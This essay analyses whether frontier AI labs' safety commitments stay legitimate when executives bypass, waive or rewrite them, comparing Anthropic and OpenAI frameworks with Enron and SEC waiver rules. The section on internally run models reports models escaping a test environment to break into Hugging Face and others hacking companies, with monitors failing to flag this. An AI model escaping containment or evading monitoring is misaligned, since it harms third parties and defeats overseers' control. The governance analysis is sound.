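# Whether AI labs' safety commitments stay legitimate when their leaders exempt themselves

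## What counts as a leadership exemption, and what legitimacy means

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman once told her the company's lawyers had decided a new AI model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed risky releases. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went to the board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026).

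The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write many of their own safety rules. A safety commitment is a rule a developer sets for itself, publicly or internally, about testing, securing, releasing or using its models. A leadership exemption occurs when senior people escape a safety rule that binds others, or one that they said bound the company. How much damage an exemption does depends on its kind and on what "legitimate" means.

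### Frameworks, internal policies and the law

The best-known safety commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer explains which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. A typical trigger is the ability to seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The safeguards might include filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

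METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies provide for some oversight and for later revisions. Only nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

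An internal policy governs day-to-day decisions, such as who signs off a launch, which board sees it first, and where staff may run an unreleased model. Outsiders usually cannot read it. An executive can skip an internal review without contradicting anything the company has published. It is also possible for a company to break a published promise while everyone inside follows the launch checklist.

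Developers adopted both kinds of rule voluntarily, but compliance is no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation (METR, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar statutes that begin to take effect in 2027, and the European Union's AI Office gained power to enforce its own rules in August 2026. California's fine falls on the developer, not on the executive who skipped a required step.

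Developers also still write the text, and they have some say over which text the law attaches to. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" and meets its legal duties through separate documents. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the legal document is much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies. OpenAI similarly wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators' requirements and keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework. The governance document covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases.

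These rules also rest on voluntary compliance in a more ordinary sense, because much of what they ask of staff is invisible from outside. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, available on its website, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best attempt. Someone who saw only the final score could not have known this. In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2005) distinguishes general compliance from "voluntary deference", which means following a rule even when nobody would detect a lapse. A safety test done carelessly looks much like one done well, so a safety commitment needs a good deal of voluntary deference to work at all.

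### Six kinds of exemption

Senior people can escape a rule in at least six ways.

- A waiver is an exception that someone with authority grants under a written procedure. Hypothetically: a safety board lets the chief executive launch a minor update without one of the usual tests, and records its reasons.
- An open bypass skips a required step without a waiver and without hiding the fact. xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test, and a week later released one that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports.
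- A concealed bypass skips the step and keeps this from people entitled to know, sometimes behind a false claim of clearance. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board, then joint with Microsoft, had approved three additions to GPT-4, and one director later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
- Selective enforcement punishes junior staff for conduct that the company tolerates in senior staff. Hypothetically: a developer dismisses an engineer for running an unreleased model outside approved systems and ignores a vice-president who does the same.
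- Discretion reserved in the text gives leaders the last word in advance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations.
- Rewriting removes the rule when it starts to bind. Anthropic at first committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, and in February 2026 it gave up that general commitment.

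These six are not all forms of wrongdoing. A waiver may be entirely proper, since any workable rule probably needs a procedure for exceptions. A leader who uses discretion that the text grants doesn't break the commitment either, but readers who remember the headline promise and forget the sentence about who decides will think the commitment is stronger than it is.

Rewriting a rule is harder to judge, because a company should change its rules when it learns something. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months, and in its 2024 review the company itself disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. The next version allowed six months. Anthropic argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but one would expect the same change from a company that simply found the deadline a nuisance, and readers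 can't tell from the new text alone which reason applied.

The 2026 rewrite was far larger, but there is a serious defence of it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, people will be tempted to quietly bypass a rule that is too hard to keep, and announcing a rewrite is better than that. Anthropic also retained a narrower promise to delay development as needed when it has clear evidence of a lead over its competitors and a highly capable model in hand or imminent. It still did not keep the original promise, and people who relied on that promise are entitled to say so.

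### Sorting a case

Five questions, asked in order, will place most cases.

1. Was there a rule? Look for the text in force on the day. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone, so the date can decide the answer. If there was no rule, the leader's decision may have been reckless, but it was not an exemption.
2. Did the rule cover this person and this decision? A rule about what engineers may do with model files might not reach the chief executive. A rule that no model ships without review reaches anyone who can ship one.
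3. Who could grant an exception? If the text gives the final say to the leader in question, the case is one of reserved discretion.
4. Did that person grant one, before anyone skipped the step? If so, it was a waiver. If not, it was a bypass.
5. Whom did the leader tell? The bypass was open if the people entitled to know heard the truth, and concealed if they heard nothing or heard something false.

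The order saves effort, since there is no point in asking who approved an exception to a rule that did not apply. It also makes clear that companies often answer a charge by disputing whether the rule applied. When xAI faced a complaint about its honesty threshold, it replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had itself classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. As Gallagher points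 out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships, so in practice the people the rule is meant to constrain also decide whether it covers them.

Two of the six kinds require going through the questions more than once. Selective enforcement shows up only when one compares how the company handled a junior employee's case with how it handled the senior one, and rewriting only when one compares the text before and after the decision. In the deployment safety board case, how to classify Murati's account depends on the fourth question, whether the lawyers had really given clearance. If she is right that they had not, this was an attempted bypass with a false claim of clearance, and it failed because she checked.

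### Legitimacy, procedural justice and hypocrisy

"Legitimate" has two meanings. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that they ought to obey a rule or an authority, and a survey can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the rule or authority deserves obedience, which is a matter for argument. The two can differ, since staff may trust a sham review or lose faith in a sound one because of a false rumour.

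The German sociologist Max Weber built his account of authority around people's belief that it is legitimate. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he distinguished authority based on tradition, on a leader's personal charisma, and on properly enacted rules. Under rule-based authority, the person giving orders is subject to the same impersonal rules as everyone else. A developer that publishes a safety framework is asking for obedience on these terms, so exempting its leader is awkward. The exemption would be much less awkward at a company that openly ran on its founder's judgement. Many technology companies rely on both rules and the founder's judgement, so two employees could see the same exemption and reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

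In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the American sociologist Mark Suchman gave organisation research its standard definition of legitimacy, which is roughly a generalised perception that an organisation's actions are proper or desirable by some shared set of norms. Because the perception is general, an organisation can survive a lapse that people see as an isolated event. It can also depart far from its norms without losing legitimacy in this sense, as long as nobody notices, though a concealed bypass may still affect its normative legitimacy.

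In an article for NYU Stern, Steven Blader and Tyler use a plainer test for the workplace, which is whether employees believe that the people who control the rules are entitled to control them. They add that legitimacy erodes when upper management does not follow ethical codes itself. That may well be true, but they draw it from the corporate scandals of the time, and the studies they describe did not test it. Tyler expressly sets aside leaders who create an unethical climate so that they can break rules for personal profit, and starts from leaders who want their employees to follow the rules. Applying this work to a leadership exemption therefore extends it beyond what it studied.

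Procedural justice is the fairness of how people make and apply decisions. It usually includes consistency (like cases are treated alike), voice (those affected get a hearing) and neutrality (the decision-maker is unbiased). It is separate from the quality of the decision, so a fair board can still approve a dangerous model. Selective enforcement is inconsistent almost by definition. Reserved discretion is more of a problem for neutrality, since the executive who can overrule the safety group is usually also responsible for revenue.

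Hypocrisy is narrower than rule-breaking. A leader is a hypocrite if she professes a rule, either demands that others follow it or takes credit for it, and doesn't follow it herself. An executive who openly argues against a rule and then ignores it has exempted himself but is not a hypocrite. Neither is one who tries to comply, fails and admits it. Researchers often measure a related concept, behavioral integrity, which is how closely followers think a leader's words and actions match. A leader can lose it innocently, for instance by changing her mind for good reasons and never explaining them.

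### Separate verdicts for staff, whistleblowers and outsiders

Whether an exemption has made a safety commitment illegitimate has no single answer, because people in different positions have different decisions to make. An employee has to decide whether to keep following the rule. A leader's breach matters less to that decision than it might seem to, because the reason for testing a model for dangerous capabilities is the danger they pose, which doesn't depend on who skipped the test.

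A potential whistleblower needs to know what she can show and which rule was broken. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of SB 53, and METR notes that this could include a breach of the developer's published safety policy. Skipping a step required only by an internal policy may not qualify on that ground, however clear the breach. Staff responsible for assessing or managing risk are also protected if they report what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe from the company's actions, even if no rule was broken.

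Outsiders, such as regulators, customers and independent evaluators, mostly want to predict whether a commitment will hold the next time it conflicts with the company's interests. They should trust a commitment less even when an exemption breaks no rule. Suppose a chief executive uses a power written into the framework to reject her safety group's advice. Staff can't point to a broken rule, and a whistleblower has little to report unless the release is dangerous. But outsiders have learned that the safeguard is only advisory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on their safety practices, found that company frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Outsiders then can't tell whose restraint the commitment depends on. They also tend to learn about exemptions late. Murati left OpenAI in 2024, and the court heard her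 account of the safety board in May 2026.

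## Reading the rule: who may grant an exception

Safety frameworks tend to put the promise near the front and the exceptions near the back. On the first page of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An appendix fourteen pages later explains who decides what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, assesses the model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a launch.

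An outsider can therefore rely only on OpenAI not deploying such a model until its chief executive is satisfied with the safeguards, which is a narrower commitment than the promise on the first page. It still has some value because OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's reasoning, employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision.

### Definitions, verbs and appointments

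The decision clause is the most important thing to find, but definitions can also weaken a rule. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in losses. A release that risked two hundred deaths could therefore fall under the legal document but not under the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

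The choice of verb also matters, because "will" binds a company and "aims to" mostly doesn't. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limited its security promise for the most dangerous models to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Under wording like that, an executive who rejects an expensive security measure may not need an exception.

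The powers to choose reviewers and interpret the rules are easy to overlook, but someone who holds either will seldom need to ask for a waiver. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, also makes the judgement calls about what it means.

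### Who decides at five developers

Anthropic's text dates from July 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company began rewriting it in August 2026.

| Question | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designate |
| Can leaders overrule safety staff? | Yes, though the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two who decide | Yes, and they can decide without the safety group |
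| Must the board know? | Yes, promptly after approval; sometimes it must approve | A board committee has "visibility", can demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions |
| Does the company record or publish deviations? | It reports noteworthy ones, generally in its next Risk Report | It tracks and investigates possible breaches, with no set duty to publish them |
| Can it relax the rule if a competitor moves first? | It makes its strictest safeguards conditional on what competitors do | Yes, on stated conditions |
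| Does the rule cover internal use? | Yes, for the internal models that add most risk | Yes, for major new agents, some large-scale internal use, and development at the highest risk level |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to holding a veto than anyone on OpenAI's safety group. The policy requires the officer and the chief executive to approve each Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of the company's models, and to decide on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The policy has no clause for resolving a disagreement between the two. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of noncompliance. A report about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director, but the policy has no matching provision for a report about the chief executive.

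Labs inform their boards in different ways. Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing directors, normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, so they can object only after the decision has been made. OpenAI's clause looks weaker because it gives directors "visibility" into a process rather than a right to a particular document. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reads his testimony as evidence that the committee has exercised real authority. That seems right, and it suggests that a board's clause alone is not enough to judge its power.

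Both companies are slow to disclose deviations. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the public could wait half a year to learn of a deviation, and the company decides which ones are noteworthy. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public. Roughly once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

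Three other large developers have specified less in advance about who decides. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies and named three internal councils as examples, but it did not make clear which council decides or who can overrule it. Meta's framework from the same month gave the decision to an unnamed leadership team. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for "risk owners", people responsible for particular dangers, but being responsible for a risk is different from having the power to stop a release. METR lists accountability among the common elements of such policies and defines it as an intention to set up oversight mechanisms. A policy can meet that definition and still leave the final decision to the chief executive.

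OpenAI may be moving away from purely advisory review, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, reported that the reviewers of this documentation would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each reviewer should be able to veto the run. Senior managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

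This would be a large change from a group that leaders can ignore. But OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, and they cover training, not release. A veto also constrains a chief executive only if he cannot overrule or replace the person who holds it. Reviewers also need someone to prepare the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

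### When a competitor moves first

Many exceptions in these documents rest on marginal risk, the danger that a company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The argument is that if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, one more such model adds little risk.

OpenAI's framework explicitly lets the company lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. No outside party has to agree that these conditions hold. The public acknowledgement is the best part of the clause, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used it.

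Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the strictest approval requirement in either company's text, and it applies to the argument that executives under competitive pressure are most likely to use. Its weakness is that the executives write the case and can probably influence how large a role marginal risk appears to play in it.

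Google DeepMind warned more vaguely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta made the comparison part of its threshold, which a model met only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival released a dangerous model, Meta's own model might no longer meet the threshold, and Meta would then have no exception to grant or disclose.

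A clause that orders a halt can still let leaders decide when it ends. OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be there. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, and that the company had given no date for resuming its largest reinforcement learning run. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework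 and set out the stronger safeguards this required.

The halt clause was thus always a promise to stop until OpenAI wrote a new standard. Under the framework's ordinary procedure, the safety group reviews changes to the text and the chief executive decides, so the person with the most to gain from resuming also approves the terms. Those terms weren't necessarily lax. The new monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and a company looking for the easiest way out of its own rule would be unlikely to choose that.

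### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best available test of how changing a rule differs from granting an exemption. The promise to pause in the earlier text, version 2.2, already had conditions. Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the safeguards for that threshold were in place. If it could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that reduced the risk to acceptable levels. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

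Anthropic bases the new policy on a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific safeguards for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. In exchange, the policy introduced Risk Reports and a public roadmap, and Anthropic presented the rewrite as an increase in transparency and accountability.

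Critics answer that a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing is hard, as it is under fierce competition. A company that drops the promise because rivals may not follow has kept it only for times when it was easy to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, suggested to *TIME* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could build gradually and never reach a moment that sets off an alarm. Another concern is who judges the argument for safety. Anthropic also judged whether a model had crossed a threshold under the old policy, but that policy's list of required safeguards gave outsiders something definite to check.

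A rule change differs from an exemption when the body with power to amend the rule makes the change publicly, for everyone, and before the old rule forbids something leaders want to do. Under Anthropic's policy, only the board can make amendments, in consultation with the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. The company published the new text and its reasons on the day the revision took effect, and the revision applies to the whole company. If the board followed its own procedure, the revision meets the conditions of authority, publicity and generality.

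The timing of the revision is harder to judge. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version took effect, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the revision did not release it from a duty it was refusing to perform for that model. But it may still have foreseen harder conflicts with later models. Leaders who foresee a conflict and amend the rule early will look better on timing than leaders who amend it late, even if their motives are the same.

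The new text also leaves an important gap. Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It also promises that, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay until it can match their safety measures. But in a close race against at least one careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This third scenario seems at least as likely as the other two, and probably more dangerous.

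On balance, the revision changed the rule rather than exempting leaders from it, because no executive escaped a requirement that still bound other people. But it also turned a good part of a binding promise into a matter for the lab's discretion. In a close race, two executives now decide whether to stop, along with the board and the Trust if the executives rely on marginal risk.

### Models that the companies run themselves

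Most published safeguards concern customers, but a company's own staff often use a model first, sometimes for months, and without the same filters. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned about this at a Washington briefing on 29 September 2026. Chan told journalists that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought running models with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some recent incidents. He and Manning had just coauthored a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder, so they are not hostile outsiders.

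Chan did not tie his remark to a specific case, and nobody has published figures on how often companies run models this way. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude models that hacked three companies during testing were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

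Whether this is an exemption depends first on why the safeguards were off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company reduced them to allow full testing of cyber risks. This is a good reason as far as it goes, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. The Preparedness Framework calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, so removing refusals for such a test follows the rule.

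The rule does not, however, permit the company to remove every other protection along with the refusals. Under the same framework, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's examples include isolated computing environments and an AI monitor that watches the model's actions. The test environment failed to isolate the models, and Gioino notes that OpenAI's own report showed its monitoring had not flagged what they were doing. A failed control is serious, but it is not an exemption. If managers had chosen to run the models without a required control, that would have been a waiver or a bypass. Whether these safeguards were required also depends on whether an evaluation counts as large-scale deployment, which the framework does not settle.

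Anthropic's policy has long treated internal use differently from general release. The 2024 version required a model at a given risk level to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards before general release, but for internal use and safety testing it required access controls and monitoring instead. Now the company must keep its practices consistent with those described in its latest Risk Report, or report noteworthy deviations. To tell whether a test without monitoring broke the policy, a reader must compare the test with that description.

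A lab does not exempt itself merely by using an unprotected model internally while giving customers more protection, since staff testing a dangerous model need different access from the public. It does exempt itself if the rule covers internal use and leaders let the company skip the controls required there. It would be a full leadership exemption if executives could use an unrestricted model but other staff could not. Anthropic's recommendations for the most advanced systems include controls to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from circumventing an internal usage policy. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For itself, it plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, among other things.

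OpenAI responded to the incidents with separate controls for each stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, describes containment during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse on release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. At least on paper, this closes much of the gap that Chan described, because a model now needs a review before staff can use it.

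### Enron's waivers

Corporate law has dealt with exceptions for senior executives for longer, and the case of Enron, an American energy trader, strongly influenced its rules. Enron's code of conduct barred officers from profiting from a business that dealt with the company, unless the chairman and chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm it. In June 1999 the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, proposed to run LJM1, a partnership that would deal with Enron. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, approved, and the board ratified his decision. In October the board did the same for a larger partnership, LJM2.

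The arrangement put Fastow on both sides of Enron's deals with the partnerships. He was supposed to protect Enron's money, but he earned more when the partnerships profited from Enron. The board knew this and required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to approve each deal, and a board committee to review the deals every year. A committee led by the law professor William Powers investigated for the board and reported in February 2002, two months after Enron went bankrupt. It found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and that the controls were poorly designed and carried out.

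Of the six kinds of exemption, these were true waivers, because the people with authority granted them in advance, with reasons and conditions on record. Enron shows that a written procedure does not guarantee that an exception is safe. Investors also had little chance to object. Enron's financial statements described Fastow only as a senior officer. Its annual proxy statements did name him, but the Powers committee found the disclosures too obscure to convey what was going on.

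### What US law requires when an executive gets a waiver

Congress responded with section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make public companies disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers, and to make them disclose immediately when they change the code or waive it for one of those officers. The SEC extended these requirements to cover the chief executive.

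The working rule is Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular filings. A company has four business days to disclose a waiver granted to its chief executive, finance chief, or chief accounting officer or controller. The company must state the nature of the waiver, the person's name and the date. It may disclose this on its website instead of the form if it has announced in advance that it will.

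Item 5.05 also covers the "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company fails to act on it within a reasonable time. If an executive skips a required step and colleagues find out but do nothing, the SEC treats that as a waiver. None of the AI frameworks quoted here has a comparable provision.

The stock exchanges decide who must approve a waiver. Section 303A.10 of the New York Stock Exchange's manual allows only the board or a board committee to waive the code of conduct for a director or executive officer. Nasdaq's Rule 5610 requires board approval. Both exchanges require companies to disclose waivers within four business days, and their rules cover more people than the SEC's, since a company may have a dozen executive officers.

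Anthropic's safety policy is looser about both approval and disclosure. Two executives can approve a Risk Report that accepts a departure from earlier practice. The board normally learns of it afterwards, and the public may have to wait for the next Risk Report. By contrast, if the chief executive wanted permission to hold a stake in a supplier, contrary to the code of conduct, the board would have to approve and investors would know within the week.

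### Whether those rules reach a safety framework

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the SEC's rules and those of its exchange now apply to it, as they have for years to Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Those rules do not automatically apply to its safety policy. Item 5.05 concerns a code of ethics, which Item 406 of the SEC's Regulation S-K defines as written standards that promote honest conduct and the ethical handling of conflicts of interest, accurate public disclosure, compliance with the law, prompt internal reporting of violations, and accountability for following the code. The definition does not include testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon. The codes that the exchanges require cover similar subjects. So a company can waive a safety test for its chief executive's favourite product without waiving any part of its code of ethics.

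The item on legal compliance offers the most promising argument. A chief executive who ordered a launch in breach of the framework that binds the company under California's SB 53 would probably break the law, and so depart from the code's requirement to obey it. If other executives knew and did nothing, the company would arguably have granted an implicit waiver and owe investors a disclosure within four business days. The company would no doubt dispute this, and could reply that a board has no power to waive a statute or that the departure was not material. The argument also would not apply directly to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents.

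The rule covers an executive's lie more easily. The code must promote accurate disclosure in SEC filings and other public communications, so a finance chief who falsely announced that a model had passed review might well have violated it. Securities fraud law could also apply if the falsehood mattered to investors. A private false assurance to a safety board would fall under the rule only if the code's general language about honest conduct covered it. A bypass that nobody lied about would probably not fall under the rule.

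Anthropic could remove most of the doubt itself by requiring compliance with its safety policy in its code of conduct. A waiver for an executive officer would then need the approval its exchange requires, and the exchange's four-day deadline would apply. The company would have less freedom to make quick exceptions, including sensible ones, and directors would have to understand what they were waiving.

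## Establishing what leaders did: the documented cases at AI labs

Much of what the public knows about safety reviews inside OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, filed against the company in 2024. Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, his lawyers tried to show that Altman was dishonest, partly by citing what former colleagues remembered Altman saying about safety reviews.

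The verdict did not settle whether those colleagues were right that Altman lied about safety reviews. On 18 May an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Even if it had, the merits concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the jury could have decided that question without considering whether a particular model had skipped a review.

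Anyone judging these cases therefore has to weigh the testimony directly. An oath helps, since perjury is a crime, but an honest witness may only be repeating what a colleague told her, so it is usually more useful to ask how she knows. The safety board's own records would be the best evidence, followed by testimony from someone who took part in the conversation. Testimony from someone who heard about it later is much weaker.

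### What the safety board had to review

Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and built products on its models, has outlined the rule. The two companies established the joint Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021. A model that reached one of the capability thresholds they defined needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product. Reviewers tried, among other things, to discover what the model could do. Microsoft says several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through this process.

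That is enough to show that a rule existed and that the review had to come first. But it is a summary for outsiders, and it omits details that matter in a dispute: whether a new feature for a model that had already passed needed its own review, whether a small public trial counted as a release, and who could grant an exception. Each of the three OpenAI cases depends on one of these details.

### Three additions to GPT-4

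In the first case, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the additions as "somewhat controversial", so the directors had some reason to care whether the safety board had approved them. Helen Toner, a director since 2021 and an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, discovered the discrepancy.

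The story comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who drew on insiders' accounts. Toner made the general charge under her own name in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that she said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well the processes were working. She was in a position to know, but she was not under oath.

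Her sworn testimony at the trial was also fairly general. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board was not confident that the information it received allowed it to make informed decisions.

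Taken together, this is good evidence that at least two directors believed Altman had misinformed them about safety. There is reasonable evidence that he misstated the number of approvals, though it comes from reporting rather than a published record. There is much less evidence about why. He may have lied, relied on a colleague's mistake, or treated an informal nod as an approval. What he said after learning of the discrepancy would be more revealing than the original statement. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's more general complaint that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation".

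OpenAI's reply to Toner does little to show whether her account is accurate. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues" and cited an outside review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety did not lead the old board to dismiss Altman. That conclusion is about the directors' motives, and it could be correct even if the safety board had approved only one of the three additions.

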